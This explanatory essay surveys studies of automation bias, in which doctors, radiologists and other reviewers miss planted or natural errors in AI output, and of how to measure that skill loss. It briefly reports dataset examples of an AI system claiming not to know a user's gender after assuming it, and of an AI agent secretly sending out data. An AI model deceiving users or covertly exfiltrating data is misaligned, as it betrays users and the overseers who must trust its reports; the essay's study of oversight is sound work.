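| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission | The patient's message, and the knowledge that these symptoms are urgent |
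| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis taken for a stomach bug | Omission | The patient's message, and the knowledge of what else could explain it |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening complication in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. The labels in the second column are based on Medical Economics' descriptions of the drafts. The last label is debatable because that draft both left out a warning and gave a wrong explanation.

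According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error. Fifteen missed the ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* adds that the average doctor missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts and only one doctor fixed all four.

For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error but at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four must have edited the text and left the error in. A hospital that took any edit as a sign of careful review would count those doctors as having checked the draft.

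Although the misses were spread evenly, twenty doctors are too few to show that omissions and inaccuracies are about equally hard to notice. If 5 of 20 doctors catch one error and 7 of 20 catch another, the true rates could be anywhere from 9% to 49% for the first and from 15% to 59% for the second. To reliably tell a true rate of 25% from one of 35%, researchers would need more than 300 doctors per error, if different doctors saw each error.

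Each kind of error also had only two examples, a problem that more doctors wouldn't solve. The six silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were all of one kind, yet their fix rates ranged from 8% to 75%. Even a typo in a drug's name can leave the name easy to recognise or turn hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, into something close to hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. To compare omissions with inaccuracies, researchers would need many drafts of each kind, preferably made from the same correct replies.

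The study does support the narrower conclusion that doctors can let through errors that could seriously harm a patient. Thirteen of the 20 doctors missed even the error that doctors fixed most often, so the true miss rate for that error is probably at least 41%. The study is weaker evidence of how well doctors tell faulty drafts from sound ones. The other 14 drafts could have served as clean items, but doctors also edit correct drafts to add a greeting or make the advice more personal, so a change to one isn't necessarily a false alarm.

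The problem did not show in the doctors' opinions of the drafts. In a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

In live use, doctors seem to rely on such drafts less than they did in the simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. In other pilots, clinicians needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. But a doctor who ignores a draft avoids its errors without noticing them, and some edits don't correct errors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) mentions unnecessary details as another reason doctors spend time editing.

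### A wrong category for a mammogram

A doctor can compare the sentences in a faulty draft with the patient's message, but an older experiment used errors that contained no text. Radiologists summarise what they see on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, as a category on a standard scale called BI-RADS. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* uses a version in which categories 1 and 2 are benign, 3 is intermediate, and 4 and 5 are malignant.

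Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists categorise 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system but was simulated. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The years of experience below come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

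| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A wrong suggestion of category "4" looks the same as a right one, with no clumsy phrase, missing step or odd detail to make a radiologist suspicious. To check it, the radiologist has to judge the image as if there were no suggestion, which is the work the suggestion was supposed to make easier. The radiologists in the study also had a heatmap they could turn on and off, as the captions in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show. A heatmap can show a radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still has to decide which category the area belongs in.

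*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, makes a similar point about the effort of checking. A doctor can quickly inspect a spot that a system marks on an image, but checking a system's conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits evidence cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

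In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, explanations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy when the AI model was deliberately biased, though we might expect them to help by giving doctors something to find fault with. Clinicians were right 61.7% of the time when they saw only the model's predictions and 63.9% when they also saw explanations.

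The fall from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists includes any benefit from right suggestions as well as any harm from wrong ones. Everyone had a suggestion for every mammogram, so there was no unaided control to separate the two. If the radiologists would have got 60% right alone, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The comparison also assumes that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were otherwise no harder than the rest.

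A wrong answer also doesn't necessarily mean that the radiologist followed the suggestion. If the right category is 2 and the suggestion is 4, a radiologist who chooses 3 has partly resisted the suggestion but still counts as wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* avoids this problem by counting an answer as automation bias, meaning too much deference to an automated suggestion, only when it matches the AI's wrong answer.

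The direction of the error also mattered. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists shifted towards it more, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 in the more experienced groups. A category that is too high can lead to unnecessary tests, while one that is too low can delay cancer treatment. A single detection rate for both therefore combines errors that differ in severity and perhaps in subtlety.

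An AI system can also mislead a radiologist by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, but unlike the mammogram experiment, it also tested readers without AI. People have similar difficulty noticing omissions in written reasoning.

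### Planted errors in diagnostic advice

A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan tested advice written in ordinary prose. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to unaltered recommendations, and the other half had access to recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

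| Recommendations | Diagnostic reasoning score | Correct first-choice diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Errors in three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The average scores appear to cover all six cases. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the gap on the three cases with faulty advice would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been larger still.

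The trial is less informative about which errors misled the doctors. Its registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them. That description doesn't specify what was wrong, since a misread blood test, a missing diagnosis and an unsuitable next step would all fit it. "Subtle" is also the researchers' own label, and Beucler and colleagues' "easy to spot" errors suggest that such labels shouldn't be trusted without a pilot.

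The score doesn't measure detection. *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), another registration of the trial, describes a scheme that gave doctors points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed them, and for sensible next steps. A doctor who realised the advice was wrong but couldn't work out the right diagnosis would lose points, while one who never opened the advice could get full marks. The researchers could have separated these cases by also asking the doctors who had read the advice whether they thought it was correct.

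The comparison group received advice without planted errors, so the 14-point difference may arise partly because the errors misled some doctors and partly because others lacked the help of sound advice. Sánchez adds that every doctor in the trial had taken the AI course. The result therefore shows that the course didn't make doctors immune to bad advice, but not whether they resisted it better than untrained doctors would have.

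### How often errors appear

Half of the recommendations in one group of the Pakistani trial were faulty. Error rates this high give researchers more data from each doctor, but people notice rare things less often than common ones.

The best-known evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports these figures and lists later studies that found the same effect with road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

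Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested in a working hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case as unusual. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session.

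| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers found | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | About 1% | 70% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Test session | 50% | 88% | 27% | 1.79 |

Seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed during normal work were found by all six readers in the test session. Those seven were clearly visible to someone who expected to find cancer.

Evans and colleagues explain the effect mainly as a shift in the criterion, along with a tendency to stop searching sooner when cancer is rare. Both catches and false alarms were lower in normal work, which fits this explanation. The d′ values, calculated here from the two rates, also differ by 0.4, but with only 50 cancers that gap could easily be due to chance. The settings also differed because the radiologists in the test session knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and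 colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful.

Hurried responses may explain part of the effect. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, but that misses are easy to reduce. People rarely missed rare targets when they could correct their responses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, however, describes the effect as hard to reduce. Reading a draft also differs from searching an image, though people caught more errors in Moses-type questions, too, when errors were more common.

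If the effect carries over to AI advice, the three experiments with doctors probably overestimated how many errors doctors would catch when errors are rare. Errors appeared in 4 of the 18 replies to patients (22%), 12 of the last 40 mammogram categories (30%), and 3 of the 6 diagnostic recommendations (50%). Sánchez judges that the error rate in the mammogram experiment is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

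Some systems in clinical use are less reliable. Sánchez also describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false and it missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes. Doctors using that model saw false alerts far more often than doctors in any of the three experiments saw planted errors. No single real-world error rate applies to every system, so researchers have to measure the rate for the system and kind of error they want to study.

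People also respond to the error rate they perceive, which can be much lower than the true one. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Although 22% of the drafts were faulty, the average doctor caught only one or two of the four errors, and so perhaps saw only one draft in 14 as faulty. People who miss errors come to believe that errors are rare, and may then check less carefully.

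The simplest precaution when testing for skill loss is to keep the share of faulty items the same in every test. The radiologists' detection rate differed by 18 percentage points between the two settings. If a hospital first tested its staff in a special session and a year later slipped the same probes into their normal work, it could see a drop of that size without any loss of skill. But testing at realistic rates takes a long time. If one draft in 100 is faulty, a doctor has to read about 2,000 drafts to encounter 20 errors. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to insert their 100 cases, and each radiologist saw only a handful of them.

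### The same error for novices and experts

An error in a draft reply to a patient can be obvious to one reader and subtle to another, as with the paracetamol advice for adults "of any weight". Suppose a parent writes that a child has been vomiting since yesterday, is always thirsty and has started wetting the bed again, and the AI drafts a reply about stomach viruses and drinking fluids. Most parents would find the reply sensible because vomiting fits a stomach virus, but a doctor who treats children with diabetes would probably object at once, because thirst and frequent urination are typical signs of untreated diabetes.

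Experts can also differ in which errors they find harder to notice. A nurse who gives vaccinations every day might notice outdated vaccine advice immediately but be less sure about the signs of a blood clot, while the opposite might be true of a vascular surgeon. A set of errors chosen to be subtle for one would therefore not suit the other.

In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but the groups did about equally well when it was right. Confidence may explain part of the difference. AuntMinnie reports that inexperienced radiologists were less sure of their own ratings, so some may have followed suggestions they suspected were wrong.

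In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans from the same 20 cases with and without AI. In some cases, the AI marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall). One such variation is an infundibulum, a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. The table shows how often readers rated scans from these cases as unremarkable, out of 30 readings per group.

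| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Without AI, the three groups gave almost the same ratings, and at least two explanations fit that result. The inexperienced readers may have judged the scans as well as the experts but lacked the confidence to overrule the AI. Alternatively, they may not have noticed the widening until the AI marked it, and then couldn't tell it from an aneurysm. In that case, they rated the scans correctly without AI because they overlooked something that the experts had seen and recognised as harmless. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by pointing to the widening, without mentioning AI, and asking the readers what it is. With only nine readers, the exact percentages may reflect the judgments of a few individuals.

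Summaries of hospital stays show a similar pattern outside planned tests, but the comparison is less controlled. In a pilot at NYU Langone Health, residents, who are doctors still in training, edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of those written by doctors. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, senior doctors who then reviewed the summaries flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. The senior doctors had more experience, but they were also reviewing the summaries, while the residents were trying to finish them.

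Researchers therefore need to match the readers in a pilot to the people they will test, in both specialty and experience. They also need to follow the same people over time, or at least report results by experience. Suppose half of the radiologists in a hospital's first test are very experienced and half are inexperienced. With the accuracy rates from the mammogram experiment, they would read about 33% of cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong. If retirements left only a quarter of the team very experienced a year later, the figure would fall to 26%, even if each radiologist were as skilled as before.

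## Planted errors compared with errors models make on their own

In the experiments with doctors, the researchers chose the errors, so they knew where each one was and what a doctor should have objected to. With natural errors, someone has to find each one before it can be used in a test, and the best-hidden ones may never be found. A collection of natural errors will therefore tend to be easier to detect than the full range of errors the system makes.

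### Leaving out the errors nobody found

Suppose an AI system's summaries contain 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and any careful reader catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. A test with all 100 errors would give a detection rate of 55%. But a researcher doesn't know where the errors are, so she first asks a colleague to find them. The colleague finds 45 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. If she builds her test from these 55, the next reader will catch about 77% of them, even though this reader is no better than the colleague.

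A second colleague could help her estimate how many errors are still undetected, just as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Each colleague would find about 55 errors, and both would find about 42.5 of the same ones. The usual formula gives 55 × 55 / 42.5, or about 71 errors in total, when there are really 100. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find, while the colleagues tend to find the same obvious ones.

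Researchers who plant errors don't have this problem, but they decide which kinds to plant and how many of each. For example, Park and colleagues planted three kinds of error about equally often, although omissions were the most common kind in the reasoning that models produced on their own.

### Mutation testing

Software engineers have long faced the same choice, because they need faults to check whether their automated tests work. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a "<" turned into a ">". Engineers run their tests on every mutant and record the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

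*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on software testing, gives the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, a and b. The original function returns a if a < b and otherwise returns b.

| Version | Result for a = 1, b = 2 | Result for a = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| "<" changed to ">" | 2 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) |
| Comparison deleted, so it always returns b | 2 (wrong) | 1 |
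| "<" changed to "≤" | 1 | 1 |

An engineer who tested only the numbers in the last column would miss the deleted comparison. No test can catch the change to "≤", because it matters only when the two numbers are equal, and then either is the right answer. People who plant errors in prose can likewise change a sentence and leave it correct.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked whether tests that detect mutants also detect real faults. They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs for bug fixes, then put each bug back into the repaired program so that the faulty and correct versions differed only by that bug. They compared the resulting 357 real faults with 230,000 mutants.

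The programs' developers had usually added or strengthened a test to expose each fault they discovered. Just and colleagues found that, for 73% of the faults, the new test also caught at least one mutant that the older tests had missed. In a separate analysis of automatically generated tests, sets of tests that caught more mutants were also more likely to catch the real fault. The number of mutants caught predicted this better than the share of the program's code that the tests ran, a simpler and more common measure.

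Individual mutants matched real faults much less closely. A new test that ran no additional code caught only two more mutants on average. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults and found a strong connection for only about 10% of the mutants. A large set of mutants can therefore be useful for judging tests even if most of the mutants don't behave much like any known fault.

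For the other 95 real faults, the new tests caught no additional mutants. In one of these faults, the programmer had forgotten to convert special characters in text before inserting it into a web page. In another, the program looked for the first full stop in a name when it needed the last one. Just and colleagues thought that better rules for making mutants could cover 32 of the 95. For the remaining 63, more than one in six of all the real faults, they saw no obvious rule that would work.

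The 73% figure also covers only faults developers had already found. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 apparent bug fixes and kept 357, because for each fault they needed a test that exposed it and a repair they could separate from other changes. Nobody knows whether undiscovered faults would have matched the mutants as often.

These results don't apply directly to human readers, because an automated test checks only what a program does, while a person reading the code also reacts to how it looks. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* compared four ways of planting faults and found that a planted fault can look very similar to a real one without behaving like it.

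### Realistic faults that were too hard

An earlier comparison shows that the way planted faults are chosen can affect how hard they are to catch. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, used a European Space Agency program with 38 real faults and seven smaller programs with hand-planted faults. They ran thousands of random sets of 100 tests on each program. In the space program, a typical set caught 76% of the real faults and 75% of the mutants. In the smaller programs, the tests caught, on average, 22 percentage points fewer of the hand-planted faults than of the mutants.

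The ten people who planted the faults tried to make them as realistic as possible. But the researchers who assembled the collection threw out about 38% of the proposed faults because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the remaining faults were harder to detect than real ones. They had real faults for only one program, which was also much larger than the others, so the way faults were selected may not explain all of the difference.

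If a researcher drops the easiest errors after a pilot, the detection rate on the remaining errors will underestimate how many errors people catch at work, even if every error looks realistic. Those errors may still be better for measuring change, since fewer of them are so easy that nearly everyone already catches them.

### Inserted and detected bugs in ChatGPT's code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested people and AI reviewers on both planted and natural errors. The OpenAI researchers were training a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. These models are long out of date, but their method of collecting the two sets of bugs is still useful.

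OpenAI paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They then ran an AI critic on the altered code three times and were supposed to check that it missed the bug at least once. The natural bugs came from ordinary ChatGPT answers that a contractor had given a low score, with a clear explanation of what was wrong.

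| | Inserted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the bug | A contractor | ChatGPT |
| How it got into the set | An AI critic missed it at least once in three tries | A contractor found it |
| Difficulty for people | Harder | Easier |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| How often raters preferred AI reviews to contractors' reviews | More than 80% | 63% |

McAleese and colleagues note that people should find the natural bugs easier to catch than the inserted ones, because a person had already caught each natural bug once. On the inserted bugs, both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught far more than the contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't always know the Python libraries involved.

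The AI reviewers' smaller lead on natural bugs doesn't necessarily mean that people are relatively better at finding natural errors. A person had already caught every bug in that set, so it left out any that people tend to miss but an AI reviewer might have found. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on inserted bugs, and one version learned to skip many types of error that were rare among those bugs. People who practise on planted errors could learn to do the same, though McAleese and colleagues didn't test this. The raters' preferences may also partly reflect style.

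Another of their experiments gives some idea of what the natural set was missing. The researchers took ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code, and asked CriticGPT to review them. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with CriticGPT's comments. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer without any comments, they gave it a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

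The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, so it isn't the share of all "flawless" answers with a serious error. Some contractors may also have accepted a wrong criticism. But the experiment suggests that many natural errors get past one person and would get past a second, and a set of bugs that contractors had found couldn't include any of these.

Reviews were easier to score when the scorers knew where the bug was. Contractors agreed more often on whether a review mentioned a particular inserted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues also trained AI models to tell altered code from untouched code, and small models did poorly, so the edits apparently left no obvious traces. Park and colleagues checked that their edited reasoning still read coherently, which served a similar purpose.

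### Errors that a model makes on request

McAleese and colleagues suggested having AI models insert the bugs, since these bugs might be closer to the errors that models make naturally. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) also had models produce errors, but to imitate students. They asked five models to write faulty answers to 37 introductory Java problems. Each answer had to run and contain exactly one logical error.

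Two annotators judged 205 real student answers and 196 from Claude Sonnet 4 without knowing which were which. They rated each error from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected a real beginner's misconception. The model's errors averaged 4.27 and the students' averaged 3.78. "Plausible" here therefore means typical of a beginner, not that a reader would believe the code was correct.

| Type of error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
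|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition, such as "and" instead of "or" | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Mistake at a boundary, such as stopping one item too early | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstanding of the problem or the intended method | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Other logical errors, including several at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

The remaining errors were of less common types. According to Keramati and colleagues, the annotators preferred the model's answers because each had one clear error that they could match to a familiar misconception. Many students' answers contained several mistakes or used an approach that couldn't work. The model imitated an "idealized novice", as it had largely been instructed to do.

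The number of errors in a text affects how often readers detect them. If a text has two unrelated errors and a reader has a 40% chance of noticing each, the reader will notice at least one 64% of the time but both only 16% of the time. Testing the reader on texts with a single error would give a detection rate of 40%, which underestimates how often they would realise that something is wrong in the two-error text and overestimates how often they could fix everything. In practice, noticing one error may also affect the chance of noticing the other, since someone who has found one may stop looking.

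The annotators also attributed 83.7% of the model's answers to students. Keramati and colleagues don't report how often the annotators did the same for the real student answers, so we can't tell from this figure how well they told the two apart. Their d′ would be about 0 if they attributed 84% of the real answers to students, and about 0.7 if they attributed 95%. The annotators mostly rated different answers, so there is no measure of their agreement.

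The models' code differed most from the students' on the problems that had taken students the most attempts. For AI probes, we would need to compare the errors a model makes on request with those it makes by accident. A model that inserts an error on purpose usually starts from the right answer and changes one thing, whereas an accidental error can come from a misunderstanding that affects the whole answer.

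### Natural errors in questions with known answers

Researchers can also find natural errors by giving a model questions with known answers and comparing its answers with the answer key. The resulting set includes even errors that no reader would notice. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,957 questions from eight datasets. This is the experiment with 416 people that Illingworth described.

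Shi and colleagues needed tasks that models often got wrong so that they would have enough errors to study. They considered more than forty datasets, tried a model on 100 to 200 questions from each promising one, and required it to score below 70%. They most often rejected a dataset because the model did too well. It scored 96% on one of these, so 300 questions would have produced only about 12 errors.

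They selected whole datasets, unlike Marcoccia and colleagues, who picked individual questions to mislead the model. Selecting whole datasets kept in the questions that the model answered correctly, but it excluded the occasional errors that AI makes on tasks it nearly always gets right, where people may be least likely to check.

Some people answered alone, and others had one of two kinds of help:

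- *Candidate answers.* Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three possible answers, each with a short argument for it. People saw them in random order and didn't know which one the model favoured.
- *Subtasks.* Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could change these and had to answer the rest.

At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's answer. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the groups' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with candidate answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with subtasks. On questions that the models got right, accuracy was higher with help, by 7.3 percentage points for Sonnet and 11.5 for Gemini.

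The 36.7% is an unaided control, not a detection rate, because people without help never saw the model's answer. The 20.6% only approximates the share of people who resisted bad advice, because Shi and colleagues classified each question by the answer the model gave in a separate run, and the help people received could differ from that answer. On two of the datasets, for example, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people.

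The effect of help varied greatly between datasets. The table shows results for five datasets, using only the questions the researchers set aside for their final evaluation.

| Dataset | What people had to judge | Alone | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-Aware | When laws or medicine treat groups differently | 37.9% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| BBEH-Safety | Puzzles and other reasoning tasks | 39.9% | 41.6% | 48.3% |
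| SafeAgent | Whether a household robot should refuse a task | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI system's message is deceptive | 46.9% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| FACTS | Factual questions that usually need a web search | 80.4% | 53.3% | 76.7% |

Across all questions, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on FACTS and 6.2 points on Liar's Bench. On FACTS, people working alone probably searched the web, though the researchers didn't record this. People given candidate answers may have picked one of Sonnet's guesses instead of searching.

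On Liar's Bench, seeing the right answer among Sonnet's candidates helped people very little. When the candidate Sonnet favoured was wrong but another was right, only 11% of the people who picked a candidate chose the right one, which is worse than choosing at random. In one conversation, an AI system gave an answer that assumed the user was male and then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet strongly favoured "not deceptive", and two of the three people who saw its candidates chose that answer, although the right one was also listed.

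The small overall change on SafeAgent combines two opposite changes. People working alone rejected unsafe detailed plans 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for people given candidate answers and 84.9% for people given subtasks. When the plan was safe, people with help were more often right. The help may just have made them more willing to approve plans, which would be a shift in their criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity.

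All these comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues recruited people for each condition in separate studies, and it isn't clear from their records that they assigned anyone at random, so the groups could have differed in skill or effort. On SafeAgent, only 11 people gave all the unaided answers, while 43 worked with subtasks. A better unaided group wouldn't explain the whole pattern, though, because it should also have done better on the questions that the models got right. It's also unclear from the experiment which kind of help is worse, because each kind used a different model.

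Small differences in how researchers process answers can also be mistaken for effects of AI. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, the software at first discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none from people working with subtasks, whose interface controlled the format. Shi and colleagues found that this difference caused most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset, and they corrected it.

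Natural errors identified from an answer key are only as reliable as the key. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of the answers in each dataset's key to be right, but even a key that meets this standard can cause many correct answers to be marked as errors. Suppose a model appears to get 65% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and 10% of the key is wrong, regardless of how the model answered. About a fifth of the model's apparent errors would then be correct answers. Shi and colleagues found doubtful cases of this kind. In one, the key treated a transcript as harmless although the AI agent in it had secretly sent out data. Anyone who agreed with the model that the agent's behaviour was suspicious would have been counted as missing an error.

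## Test items in studies of skill loss

To find out whether people have lost skill, researchers test them without AI at least twice and compare the scores. The comparison works only if the tests are equally hard and detection rates aren't close to their ceiling or floor.

### The same loss with easy and hard errors

Item response theory, which exam designers use to study how well questions work, offers a simple formula for the chance that someone detects an error. It puts the person's skill and the error's difficulty on the same scale:

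detection probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

The model sets a person's chance of detecting an error at 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − skill)), so they detect it half of the time when skill and difficulty are equal. Suppose a year of relying on AI lowers someone's skill from 0 to −0.5. Their chance of detecting an error with a difficulty of 0 then falls from 50% to 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or 37.8%.

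The last column below shows how many answers a researcher would need in each test for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant drop, assuming the answers are independent.

| Difficulty of the error | Detection before | Detection after | Drop in points | Answers needed per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (very easy) | 95.3% | 92.4% | 3 | 1,100 |
| −1 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 11 | 290 |
| 0 (medium) | 50.0% | 37.8% | 12 | 250 |
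| 1 | 26.9% | 18.2% | 9 | 360 |
| 3 (very hard) | 4.7% | 2.9% | 2 | 1,800 |

The person lost the same amount of skill in every row. With 250 answers per test, a researcher would probably find the loss using medium errors, but would have only about a 26% chance of finding it with very easy errors and about 18% with very hard ones. Most studies using very easy or very hard errors would therefore report no significant decline, and readers might conclude that people had kept their skill. To interpret a null result, readers need to know the detection rate in the first test and the smallest drop the study could reliably have found.

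The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment differ enough for this to matter. If programmers' skill fell by 0.5, the formula predicts that the share who fixed the ignored refunds would fall from 75% to 65%, and the share who fixed the merged back-to-back classes would fall from 8% to 5%.

Comparing raw drops between kinds of error is also misleading, because the kind with the largest decline in detection depends on the measure used. In percentage points, detection fell most for the medium errors in the table. As a share of the errors people had been catching, it fell most for very hard errors, at 38%, compared with 24% for medium ones and 3% for very easy ones. The proportional increase in misses was largest for very easy errors, where the miss rate rose from 4.7% to 7.6%, an increase of 60%.

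To compare the kinds of error fairly, researchers can convert each rate to log odds, ln(rate / (1 − rate)). The very easy errors then go from 3.0 to 2.5, the medium ones from 0 to −0.5 and the very hard ones from −3.0 to −3.5, a loss of 0.5 for each kind. The function z in the formula for d′ stretches the ends of the scale in a similar way. With either conversion, researchers would still need far more answers for very easy or very hard errors than for medium ones. The raw rates also matter in practice, since 60% more misses of very easy errors could do a lot of harm if those errors are severe.

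The formula assumes that a single skill affects detection of every error equally, which is often false. Someone can forget how relative changes work and still recognise an SQL injection. The table shows what to expect if one general skill declines. If detection of very easy errors fell by 20 points and detection of medium ones by only five, people would probably have lost a skill specific to the easy errors.

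### A month of judging real and fake news

For *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues tested the same people repeatedly. Sixty-seven people in the US and UK completed sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Each session had three parts:

1. Participants judged four news items alone. Each item was a picture with a headline, and two of the four were AI-generated fakes.
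2. They discussed the same four items with a chatbot, which argued for the right answer, and judged them again.
3. They judged four new items alone.

Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points when people had the chatbot's help. But accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was lower in week 4 than in week 0. The paper's abstract gives the fall as 15.3%, but the detailed results show that it was 15.3 percentage points. If accuracy started at 75%, for example, a 15.3% fall would bring it to 63.5%, and a 15.3-point fall would bring it to 59.7%.

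MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* correctly reports the fall in percentage points but wrongly says it was measured from before the study. The researchers compared week 4 with the end of the first session, after participants had talked to the chatbot.

Accuracy on fakes fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items fell by 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

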